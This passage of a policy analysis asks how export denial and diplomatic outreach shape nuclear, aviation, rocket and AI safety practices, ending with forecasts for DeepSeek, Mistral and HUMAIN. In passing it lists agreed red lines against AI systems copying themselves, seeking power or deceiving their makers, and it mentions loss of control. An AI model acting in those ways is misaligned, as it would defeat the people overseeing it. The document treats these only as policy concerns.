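Contact did not stop altogether, either. AERB's *International Co-operation* states that India has exchanged accident reports through an international system since the system began in 1980, six years after the cutoff. India and Pakistan also joined the information exchange of the CANDU Owners Group, an association of operators of Canadian-designed reactors, in the late 1980s, according to group reports collected by David Martin, a Canadian campaigner against nuclear cooperation with India. In 1991 the group sent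 20 reports to India's operator and 92 to Pakistan's, in response to requests. India received fewer even though it had several such reactors and Pakistan had only one, so Canadian policy can hardly be the main reason for India's low number. The restrictions did have some effect, since the group complained in the mid-1990s that Canadian export policy impeded the flow of information to both countries.

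India was slowest to accept foreign inspectors. A team organized by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first reviewed the operation of an Indian plant, Rajasthan, in late 2012. The Parliament of India records that the experts came from eight countries and found thirteen good practices. Dalton (2012), in *First OSART Mission To India Suggests Rajasthan Safety Improvements*, reports that they also asked for better upkeep of electrical cables and fire doors, 19 years after cables had burned at Narora.

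Sales to India had been legal again for four years by then, and NDTV attributes the visit to public alarm after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It adds that Pakistan, which suppliers had also cut off, accepted a similar review in 2004, so denial alone didn't keep inspectors out. India had long resisted international safeguards on the reactors it built itself, and it may have seen little difference between weapons inspectors and safety inspectors. It was more open to reviews by other plant operators. According to Business Standard's *IAEA experts to begin review of nuclear plants in Raj tomorrow*, every Indian plant had already had a review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which belongs to the operating companies and keeps its findings confidential.

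Martin argues, by contrast, that refusing safety help would have made people safer, because India would probably have had to close two aging reactors at Rajasthan and Pakistan its reactor at Karachi. He also worries that advice on protecting workers from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, could help a weapons program. The argument about closures is plausible for Karachi, whose pressure tubes used an alloy prone to becoming brittle. It is weaker for Rajasthan, since Indian officials said in 1995 that they would replace one reactor's tubes without Canada "even if it takes longer".

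### Airlines in Iran and Russia

Airliners need a steady supply of certified parts, so denial can affect aviation safety without changing anyone's attitudes. The United States began restricting aircraft and parts for Iran after the 1979 revolution. Iranian airlines kept old Western jets flying and supplemented them with Soviet-designed aircraft. In 2005, a report for the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization warned that the sanctions were endangering passengers by blocking parts and repairs.

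Iran's crashes only partly support that warning. In July 2009 an engine broke apart on a Russian-built Tupolev and 168 people died. Sanctions help to explain why Iranian airlines were flying old Tupolevs. In February 2018 a French-Italian turboprop hit a mountain, killing 66 people. Investigators mainly blamed the crew, and sanctions don't explain why a crew would descend too low in bad weather.

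European inspectors had some influence because Iran Air wanted to fly to Europe. In 2010 the European Union barred much of the airline's fleet on safety grounds. After the nuclear agreement eased sanctions, European officials visited Tehran in April 2016, and two months later the EU let most of the fleet return. This fits the foreign-customer mechanism, though better political relations may have made the inspectors' visit possible.

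A country can have less to lose from breaking safety rules once others have cut it off, as happened with Russian aviation. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned sales of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russian airlines. Russia kept more than 400 foreign-owned jets and put many of them on its own register without the consent of the countries where they were already registered. Bermuda, which had certified many of them, said it could no longer confirm that they were safe and suspended their certificates. The EU banned 21 Russian airlines in April, the United States downgraded its rating of Russia's aviation regulator, and ICAO later issued a formal safety warning. Before the cutoff, these penalties would have closed Russia's routes to the West, but mutual airspace closures had already ended most of those routes.

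Yet from the start of the sanctions through the end of 2024, no Russian airline had a fatal crash in a Boeing or an Airbus. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Worldwide, airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or 0.17 per million. If Russian airlines made roughly three million flights over the period, the chance of no fatal crash at all would be

normal risk: e^(−0.17 × 3) ≈ 60%

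triple the normal risk: e^(−0.17 × 3 × 3) ≈ 22%

A clean record is therefore less than three times as likely if safety is normal as it is if flying has become three times as dangerous, and it would be even weaker evidence if we counted only flights on Western jets. The withdrawal of the certificates is a much earlier sign that something has changed, even if it partly reflects a dispute over ownership. Severe AI accidents are also rare, so a forecaster will learn more from test reports and inspection rights than from waiting for a disaster.

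### Chinese rockets after the 1996 crash

On February 15, 1996, a new Chinese rocket, the Long March 3B, veered off course seconds after liftoff and hit a hillside near its launch site at Xichang. It was carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built communications satellite. The official toll was six dead and 57 injured, but some foreign witnesses suspected many more.

Insurers wouldn't cover further launches without an independent review, so engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes examined the Chinese investigation. They questioned its explanation of the guidance failure, and Chinese engineers then found a different fault in the guidance unit. The US government decided that this help was an unlicensed transfer of missile technology. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003, in a case that also covered an earlier failure.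 Congress meanwhile tightened satellite export controls and required American companies to get a license before helping investigate a foreign launch failure.

This is a clear case of denying safety contact, yet the rockets became more reliable. After another failure in August 1996, the Long March family flew about 75 consecutive missions without another until August 2009. China had strong reasons of its own to fix the rockets, which carried its satellites and, from 2003, its astronauts. But the American review happened before the penalties, so the record doesn't show that China could have improved the rockets without it. The new licensing rule also kept most Western satellites off Chinese rockets, which ended the involvement of the insurers who had demanded the review.

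Safety for people on the ground improved much less. Three of China's main launch sites are far inland, and spent stages kept falling near villages. In November 2019 a Long March 3B booster wrecked a house in southern China. Between 2020 and 2022, four large stages of the newer Long March 5B fell back to Earth uncontrolled. Denial did not cause this problem, because the government had put the older sites inland for military security long before any American sanctions. Still, the case shows that a denied program will work hard to prevent failures that destroy its own satellites, while reducing risks to other people depends more on rules, publicity and outside pressure. Frontier safety norms mostly address risks to other people.

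### Soviet reactors before and after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union designed and built its own reactors, so it was never cut off from a foreign supplier as India was. But Western countries restricted its access to computers and electronics, and its own secrecy kept its engineers apart from foreigners and even from one another. In 1983, tests of a new reactor in Lithuania showed that the control rods could briefly raise the power as they entered the core, instead of lowering it. The designers told other plants that they would make changes, but they had not made them by April 26, 1986, when the same defect contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

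The Chernobyl disaster led to contact between Soviet and foreign nuclear specialists within months. In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign colleagues in Vienna a detailed account of the accident, and in September governments adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and providing help after them. Operators added absorbers to the remaining reactors of the same type and cut the time needed to insert the control rods from 18 seconds to 12. According to the reports in Martin's collection, the CANDU Owners Group had tried for several years to reach Soviet specialists about their reactors and succeeded in 1988 or 1989. In May 1989, operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow.

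All this happened under Western export controls, which lasted until 1994. A bad enough accident can therefore lead to safety contact even while denial continues. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and warmer relations with the West must have helped, and an accident in 1980 might have led to much less contact. The far less serious accident at Narora also led to some contact. American and Indian regulators began a safety dialogue in July 1994, with fire protection on the agenda.

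### Rivalry as a cause of both denial and distrust

Governments mostly deny technology to countries they already distrust. Those countries distrust them in return and would be wary of their inspectors even if chip supplies continued. Simply comparing denied and supplied programs therefore counts some of the harm from rivalry as an effect of denial.

One way around this is to look at a US rival that had access to American aircraft. Chinese airlines had a series of terrible crashes in the early 1990s. They kept buying American aircraft, and Boeing and the US aviation regulator helped train Chinese staff and inspectors. Between August 2010 and March 2022, Chinese airlines had no fatal passenger crashes. This record is much better than Iran's and suggests that access can greatly improve safety even when the two governments are wary of each other. But China's relations with the United States in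 the 1990s were much better than Iran's, and its airlines were richer. Access also didn't make China open about crashes. Three years after a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, China had not published a full report.

India offers a cleaner comparison, because its political relations with the United States changed while the ban on Western reactor sales stayed in place. Washington suspended the four-year-old safety dialogue after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. *US, India resume nuclear safety dialogue* (Sengupta, 2003) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in November 2001 to revive it. American regulators returned in February 2003, and *US, India resume nuclear cooperation* (Dawn, 2003) again lists fire safety among the topics. Suppliers did not lift their ban until 2008, so the change in political relations can explain why contact stopped and restarted,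 but the ban can't.

France didn't follow the American suspension. It signed a safety agreement with AERB in 1999, a year after the weapons tests. India also ratified the international Convention on Nuclear Safety in March 2005. The ban was still in force when India submitted its first national report in 2007 and took 143 questions on it from other members.

India, a denied friend, has kept its safety contacts even where restrictions remained. The United States listed more than 200 Indian entities after the 1998 tests, and some stayed on the list long after the two countries signed a nuclear agreement in 2008, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US to revoke historical restrictions on India's nuclear entities*. Regulators from both countries still met near Washington in August 2025 to discuss topics including the use of AI in regulation (AERB, 2025). Similarly, Canada ended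 nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in 1976 but in the early 1990s approved an IAEA-supervised project to inspect the Karachi reactor.

Denied rivals have formally had such exceptions. American rules allow licenses for parts that Iranian airliners need to fly safely, and the EU exempts technical work with Russia through ICAO. But these exceptions depend on willing companies and banks, and penalties like Loral's give them good reason to stay away. So a supplier can usually protect the safety work when it denies a friend, but when it denies a rival, companies and banks also avoid contacts that the rules permit.

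Rivalry probably explains more of the lack of contact on safety than denial does, but denial contributes by giving a rival's officials a concrete reason to suspect the next safety proposal. In Acharya's terms, it makes local advocates easier to dismiss as foreign agents. Chinese AI companies have written safety documents despite the chip controls, so the suspicion evidently doesn't extend to every safety practice.

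### The practices that denial harms most and least

The cases are too few and too different for a statistical estimate, but they do support a ranking. It is convenient to express each effect as a multiplier on the odds, because a multiplier can't push a probability below zero. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Suppose a developer would have a 20 percent chance of adopting a practice without denial, which is odds of 0.25. A multiplier of 0.5 halves the odds to 0.125, and the probability becomes

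0.125 / (1 + 0.125) ≈ 11%

The ranges below are judgments for the period to the end of 2028, and each should have about an 80 percent chance of containing the true effect. They compare a denied program with the same program if the controls ended but political relations did not change. A value below 1 means denial makes the practice less likely.

| Practice | Denied rival | Denied friend | Most relevant evidence |
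|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or accident investigation by foreigners | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | Penalties after Intelsat 708; exceptions for Karachi |
| Publishing unflattering results | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | India's preference for confidential peer review |
| Delaying a launch or release for safety | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.1 | Unrepaired faults in Indian reactors |
| Testing in-house | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | Long March reliability after 1996 |
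| Testing by an independent domestic body | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | AERB's weakness, which had mostly domestic causes |
| Writing a safety framework | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.2 | Published methods that anyone can copy |

Denial harms foreign testing most because such testing needs permission from both governments and exposes a program's weaknesses to a rival. For AI, the harm is largely limited to testing before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign institute can test the model without permission, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

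Denial harms written frameworks least, and could even encourage them if a developer wants to reassure customers who worry about its government. But a written framework is weaker evidence of conduct than the other practices in the table, since Narora's operator had the relevant guidance and ignored it. The range for delaying a release is wide because none of these cases measures it directly. A denied developer in a hurry has a reason not to wait, but Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while subject to the chip controls.

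A single event could greatly change the range in the top row. If a leading Chinese developer gave a British or American institute access to a model before release while the chip controls remained in force, the lower end of the range for rivals would be too pessimistic. If Washington lifted the controls and Chinese developers still refused such access for several years, rivalry would explain their refusal better than the controls, and the whole range should move close to 1.

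## Estimating what outreach can change

Outreach is deliberate contact meant to spread safety practices. It includes expert exchanges, joint testing, official talks and access to technology conditional on safety measures. A Chinese developer, for example, won't let a British or American institute test an unreleased model unless people on both sides first agree on what the testers may see. The closest precedents are the several times the United States has tried to make a rival's nuclear arsenal safer.

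### Sharing locks with nuclear rivals

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether these attempts worked depended on how complex the technology was. If a safety device is simple, the recipient's engineers can build their own once they have heard of it. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and can't fully write down. Specialists have to pass that on in person while discussing very sensitive equipment, and they will only do so if regular contact has built up trust.

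The permissive action link, a coded lock in a nuclear weapon, is a good example because it is easy to explain but hard to build. It blocks the firing circuit until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer with the weapon can't set it off. Many versions disable themselves after a few wrong codes. The lock must be buried so deep in the warhead that nobody can wire around it, which requires detailed knowledge of that warhead.

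In the Soviet case (1961–63), sharing the idea may have been enough. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to copy them because Americans would be the victims of an unauthorized Soviet launch. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its own weapons, but its leaders had their own reasons to keep control of those weapons and might have added the locks anyway.

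China had much more contact with American scientists from 1990 to 1999 but received less help. Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for most of that decade, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, safety and security and was "eager to learn". American and Chinese laboratories cooperated on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, but the Clinton administration refused to share its warhead locks. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that officials feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and expose how American warheads worked. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchange ended.

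Pakistan (1998–2003) had almost no such contact. American officials debated sharing the locks after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Government lawyers objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it, because the treaty doesn't recognize Pakistan as a nuclear power. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a backdoor, a hidden way for the United States to disable the weapon. The United States instead spent about $100 million by 2007 on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detectors and training, according to Sanger and Broad.

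Russia received the most complex help, from 1994 to 2007. Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in February 1992, and a 1994 agreement on warhead safety and security let U.S. and Russian scientists work together. They agreed in advance which subjects were off limits and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques rather than particular designs. Both governments also declassified some warhead information to make these discussions easier.

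### How far four cases can be trusted

Ding's theory fits all four outcomes. Suppose that a correct theory would predict each outcome 80 percent of the time and a useless one 50 percent of the time. Four hits out of four would then favor the theory by

0.8⁴ / 0.5⁴ ≈ 6.6

That overstates the evidence, because anyone who builds a theory from history already knows how the cases ended. Multiplying the odds by two or three is more reasonable, and would move a forecaster from 50 percent to between 67 and 75 percent.

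Other explanations also fit some of the cases. The United States paid for much of the work in Russia when the Russian laboratories were desperately short of money. The exchange with China ended over an American spy scandal, and American lawyers obstructed help to Pakistan. But friendly relations can't explain every case, because the Soviet Union learned about the locks at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

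How to code China is also debatable. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes American cooperation with China as successful but limited, and credits both joint and independent efforts for better security in the two countries and Russia. So China looks like a failure for warhead locks and a partial success for guarding nuclear material. Ding also measures whether the technology was transferred, not the thefts or launches it prevented, which nobody can count.

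Some opponents of sharing the locks argued that safety help rewards a country for building the bomb and could make it bolder. Analysts have long believed that Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which slows a launch but is fairly safe. A general who trusts a coded lock might be more willing to store them assembled and close to the front.

This objection applies to some AI safety practices much more than others. Safeguards that make a model more obedient also make it a better product, and a developer that trusts them may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of safety work that turned out to give little protection. Dangerous-capability tests are less likely to embolden developers, because a bad result gives them a reason to wait, so a cautious outreach program would start with these tests.

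### Which AI safety practices travel easily

Ding's distinction between ideas and know-how works for AI, but it doesn't address the problem that sharing some practices reveals what a model can do or how to misuse it. The table therefore lists whether a practice is an idea or know-how separately from whether sharing it would reveal such information.

| Practice | Can a developer copy it from a document? | What joint work adds | What sharing could reveal |
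|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Advice on drafting | Very little |
| Model card with test results | Yes | Agreement on comparable measures | Roughly how capable the model is |
| Public tests of dangerous capabilities | Mostly | Skill at getting a model to do its best | Which tasks the model is good at |
| Private tests on biological weapons | No | Expert writers and graders | The questions, which may be hazardous themselves |
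| Safeguards that resist determined attackers | Partly | Repeated rounds of attack and repair | Working methods of getting around them |
| Outside testing before release | No | Secure access and agreed rules | An unreleased model's full abilities |
| Incident reports | The form, yes | Agreement on what counts as serious | Security holes and embarrassing failures |

The Chinese record fits the top and bottom of this sorting. DeepSeek did not need American outreach to write its framework. Chinese safeguards are much further behind, and no leading Chinese developer has given a foreign government institute early access.

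Testing takes more skill than it appears to. A weak result can mean that the model is safe, or that the tester gave it too few attempts, poor tools or badly worded instructions. Developers that copy a published test without learning to run it well will tend to conclude that their own models are harmless. They could then publish scores that are far too low, in good faith, and still reach rung 3 of the adoption ladder.

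The fear of backdoors is easier to address in software than it was with sealed locks. The UK's AI Security Institute published the code of Inspect, its testing tool, in May 2024, so a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi can read all of it and run it on its own machines without telling anyone. But a foreign tester has to keep its private test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model on the answers, and this secrecy revives the fear of backdoors.

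American scientists partly got around a similar problem with France in the 1970s. In a method called "twenty questions", French weapons designers described their plans, and the Americans said only whether they were on the right track. An AI tester could similarly listen to a developer explain how it tests for biological risk and point out a weak step without sharing any test questions. The answers would still reveal some information, and the Americans trusted France much more than they trust China.

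### Scientific exchanges and government institutes

Singapore is a convenient host because American and Chinese researchers can both go there without much political trouble. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met there, including staff of leading American developers and of Chinese universities. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies subjects where rivals have an interest in sharing information, as competing aircraft makers do about accidents.

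An agenda like this spreads ideas, which is the easy part according to Ding's theory. Meeting for a few days every year or so is not enough for the harder parts. The exchange could still matter indirectly if researchers who meet in Singapore later write papers or run tests together.

The network of government AI institutes gets closer to joint work. It began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By mid-2025, members had run three joint testing exercises, the last on AI agents. They compared how settings such as the number of attempts affected the results and had to work out how to test in languages other than English, details that a framework document leaves out.

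The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes included France, Japan and South Korea, but not China, India, Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The network therefore reaches several sovereign AI programs, but it gives the most testing practice to countries that already had good access to American and British testers. Its institutes can't make a company submit a model. South Korea's membership did not lead its science ministry to favor developers with safety frameworks in the national model contest.

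Unofficial talks have reached further into China. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists, who agreed on red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under these, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, seek power or deceive their makers. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers several of the same risks and refers to the red lines in the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

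If the Beijing statement did influence DeepSeek, the influence took 33 months to appear. But DeepSeek could just as well have drawn on the EU's code of practice, and the scientists most likely to attend the talks were those already worried about these risks. A forecaster should give the talks some credit for the wording of Chinese policies and very little for the decision to publish them.

Unofficial contact can outlast official engagement. In July 2026, NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear security, took part in an expert dialogue near Beijing, at a center that the American and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, but the experts have met several times since 2018. These meetings keep people acquainted, which could save a year or more if the governments start talking again.

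### The US-China dialogue and the missing November meeting

Official US-China talks on AI restarted in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to them in Beijing in May, and the first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Trade officials can endorse testing together, but they can't teach each other how to do it.

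On September 25 and 26 the United States and China announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but their texts differ slightly on when the next exchange would occur. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". An October meeting would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one, so anyone writing a forecast question about the exchange should say which text counts.

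It is unclear whether the meeting took place. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Trump and Xi met on November 19 and discussed AI, but the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention a session of the dialogue.

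The right code is "unconfirmed" until either government gives a date for a session of the dialogue and says who attended, because a leaders' summit doesn't count as a session. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the next natural occasion for an announcement.

The summit's results don't count toward the adoption ladder. Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That resembles the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither calls for companies to test anything. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but doesn't describe them, so forecasters can't do much with that agreement until someone publishes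 a text.

If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into a power grid in the other, a quick message through the incident channel might stop the victim from treating the accident as an attack. But EconoTimes points out that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks before the channel has to carry its first warning. Experience supports this. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a phone line existed.

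Denying chips doesn't automatically end high-level contact. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders met anyway. New controls may have a larger effect on the technical contact that Ding's theory calls for, since a Chinese developer has to decide whether to trust an American tester whose government has just tried to cut off the developer's rented chips.

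American supporters of the talks can make this worse. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials value safety talks for the insight they give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make to a skeptical Congress, but Chinese analysts suspect that joint testing is meant to give Washington this same insight.

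### What the Gulf chip agreements require

The UAE and Saudi Arabia need American licenses for the many chips they want, so Washington could have asked for safety practices in return more easily there than anywhere else. The public terms contain no sign that it did.

In May 2025, the White House announced an AI partnership with the UAE that included a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security rules further with American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and invest in data centers in the United States. That November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The published terms are mainly meant to keep the chips and the data they process away from China. They don't mention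 dangerous-capability tests, published frameworks or outside testing of models. The governments did not publish the full texts with their announcements, so they may have agreed to such terms privately, but forecasters couldn't use undisclosed terms to resolve a question.

The American export program for complete AI packages has the same emphasis. The July 2025 executive order behind it requires measures for the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems, which would help prevent model theft. A buyer could meet these requirements without checking whether the model helps people make a pathogen.

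When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement, worked out with the US and UAE governments, that covered responsible AI as well as security and trade law. G42 published its frontier safety framework ten months later. The Seoul deadline and help from METR are more direct explanations for the framework, but the agreement shows that an American supplier can include responsible AI terms alongside security terms and still close the deal.

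### Assured access in exchange for safety

Assured access would go further, with a supplier promising to keep providing chips or models as long as the customer kept specified safety practices. The UAE has already accepted a similar bargain for nuclear power. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up making its own nuclear fuel and reprocessing spent fuel, the two activities that can also produce material for bombs. In return it got American cooperation, and it later built four large reactors with a South Korean supplier. Saudi Arabia resisted the same terms for many years, so the UAE's acceptance of a bargain doesn't guarantee that its neighbors will accept it too.

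Whether a program accepts depends on how much the promise changes its prospects. Let V be the yearly value of access, c the yearly cost of the safety practices, q the chance of keeping access if the program adopts them, and r the chance of keeping it if the program refuses. Adoption pays if

(q − r) × V > c

Suppose access is worth $1 billion a year and the practices cost $20 million. These numbers are invented, but they show where the leverage is:

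| Program | q | r | (q − r) × V | Does adoption pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on American licenses | 0.90 | 0.60 | $300 million | Yes |
| Ally with secure supply | 0.95 | 0.94 | $10 million | No |
| Rival under a lasting ban | 0.05 | 0.05 | $0 | No |

Critics who call American leverage weak are right about the last two rows. In the first row, it is weak mostly because Washington chooses to license chips to Gulf companies without asking for frontier safety practices. As long as it does, r is close to q and the companies have nothing to gain by volunteering those practices.

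With China, V may be low too. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that China had ordered few of them because it was building its own chip industry. He has reason to present the controls as a success, but if he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would achieve little, and offering better chips would give up much of the delay that the controls are meant to produce.

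American credibility affects the formula through q, because a government that remembers either of two past cutoffs will discount an American promise. When two Anthropic models were suspended in June 2026, close allies lost access along with everyone else, whatever their safety record. The earlier case involved India's Tarapur reactors, which the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply with fuel for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress changed the law, American shipments stopped, and France took over as supplier in 1982.

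A supplier can make the promise more believable by listing the grounds for a cutoff in advance, requiring notice, and letting a customer that passes an agreed test keep its access during a dispute. Chips already delivered are the best assurance, because they keep working. For models, a second supplier helps, as France did with reactor fuel at Tarapur. None of these measures fully protects a customer from an American emergency order, which is still a good reason not to rely on assured access for hosted models.

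The parties also have to want roughly the same thing. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI regulation and Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Many other governments worry more about jobs and dependence on foreign suppliers than about rogue models. A government that doesn't believe in the risk will do the minimum needed to keep receiving chips and stop when it can.

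Rivals can share a concern about one risk while disagreeing about others. In 1962, the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to prevent an unauthorized nuclear launch, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Criminal use of AI for hacking is a promising shared concern today, since it threatens Chinese and Gulf banks as much as American ones. Loss of control over AI is harder to start with because officials find it more remote, although DeepSeek and the Chinese standards committee already list it as a risk.

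### How much outreach should move a forecast

The estimates below, like those for the effects of denial, are multipliers on the odds, with 80 percent ranges, for the period to the end of 2028. Each compares a program that receives the new outreach with the same program without it. Most are based on one or two cases.

| New outreach | Practice most affected | Multiplier | Time to a visible effect |
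|---|---|---|---|
| Open scientific meetings | Writing a framework | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1 to 3 years |
| Published testing tools | Testing in-house and publishing results | 1.1 to 1.5 | 6 to 18 months |
| Help with drafting | Writing a framework, if the developer already wants one | 1.2 to 2.0 | 3 to 12 months |
| A summit deadline with named signatories | Writing a framework | 1.2 to 2.5 | Within a few months of the deadline |
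| Joint testing by government institutes | Outside testing before release | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1 to 2 years |
| Unofficial US-China expert talks | Wording of Chinese frameworks | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1 to 3 years |
| US-China dialogue among officials only | Outside testing before release | 1.0 to 1.1 | 2 years or more |
| US-China technical group that meets regularly | Outside testing before release | 1.1 to 2.5 | 2 years or more |
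| US-China incident channel | None on the ladder | 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Assured access with written safety terms | Framework and outside testing in programs that need licenses | 1.5 to 4.0 | 6 to 18 months |

The summit deadline has a fairly high range, but not the highest, because only half of the foreign signatories with chip access kept their Seoul promise. Assured access has no direct precedent in AI, but it has the highest range because the Gulf companies have already changed their security practices to get chips.

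The ranges apply only to new outreach, because a starting probability based on developers' past behavior already includes the effects of the Seoul summit and earlier expert talks. The rows also aren't independent, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply them together. The same few researchers often attend the Singapore meetings, take part in the unofficial talks and advise on frameworks, and warmer relations between governments would produce several kinds of outreach at once.

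Even a large multiplier can have a small effect on a forecast if the outreach probably won't happen. Suppose a Chinese developer has a 5 percent chance of giving a foreign government institute access before release by the end of 2028, and that a regular US-China technical group would double the odds. The probability with the group would be about 9.5 percent. If there is a 25 percent chance that such a group will exist in time, the forecast becomes

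0.25 × 9.5% + 0.75 × 5% ≈ 6.1%

So the prospect of a technical group adds only about one percentage point. A forecaster who raised the estimate to 15 percent after reading about the September agreement would be assuming that the group exists, meets often and works unusually well.

The possible change is much larger in the Gulf. If a company that needs American licenses has a 30 percent chance of submitting its next major model to outside testing, and written safety terms would triple the odds, the probability with those terms is about 56 percent. If there is only a 10 percent chance that Washington adds them, the forecast rises from 30 to about 33 percent. But if a new license did include a testing requirement, the forecast should rise most of the way to 56 percent on the day the text is published, before anyone tests a model.

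## Combining the estimates into forecasts for three programs

DeepSeek, Mistral and HUMAIN depend on American technology in different ways. The United States denies DeepSeek its best chips, Mistral buys them freely, and HUMAIN needs a license for them. Forecasting what each will do means combining the separate estimates for denial, law and outreach. These three questions all close on December 31, 2027:

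1. Will DeepSeek publish dangerous-capability results for its most capable new model no later than the day the public first gets access? The model is whichever DeepSeek release after December 5, 2026 ranks highest on Artificial Analysis's overall index at the close. The results need a score or a specific finding in at least one of the four risk areas in DeepSeek's policy, and an outside tester may supply them. If DeepSeek releases nothing new, the answer is no.
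2. Will Mistral's website have a framework of its own that names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and commits Mistral to delaying, restricting or canceling the release of a model that reaches it?
3. Will HUMAIN's website have any framework of its own that names a dangerous capability, a threshold and a response, even if the response is only an extra filter?

### Checking that the questions are still open

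DeepSeek came close to meeting the first condition in November. Concordia AI published dangerous-capability results for V4 Pro 0813 on November 26, but that was 105 days after the model's release, and the question covers only later models. The December 3 policy doesn't meet the condition either, because it contains promises about future model cards but no results.

The Future of Life Institute recorded no published framework from Mistral on June 3, 2026. When Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in October, it reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on three public test sets, compared with 51 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These refusal rates measure how well a safeguard works, but they don't set a level of danger at which Mistral would hold a model back. Companies sometimes post legal documents without announcing them, so a forecaster should check Mistral's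 website before using the estimate below.

HUMAIN is the hardest of the three programs to check because METR's list of frameworks is a year old and the AI Safety Index leaves HUMAIN out. The forecast assumes that HUMAIN published nothing in 2026. If its website has a qualifying document, the arithmetic no longer applies, and the forecast depends on whether the document will still be there when the question closes.

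### Updating in odds form

A forecaster starts from a base rate and then adjusts it for evidence about the particular company. The adjustment is easiest in odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose some piece of evidence is three times likelier to appear if adoption is coming than if it isn't. The forecaster multiplies the first number by three, which gives odds of 3 to 4, or

3 / (3 + 4) ≈ 43 percent

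Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a number called a likelihood ratio. The ratio for a second piece should reflect only the information it adds to the first.

### DeepSeek and its promised model cards

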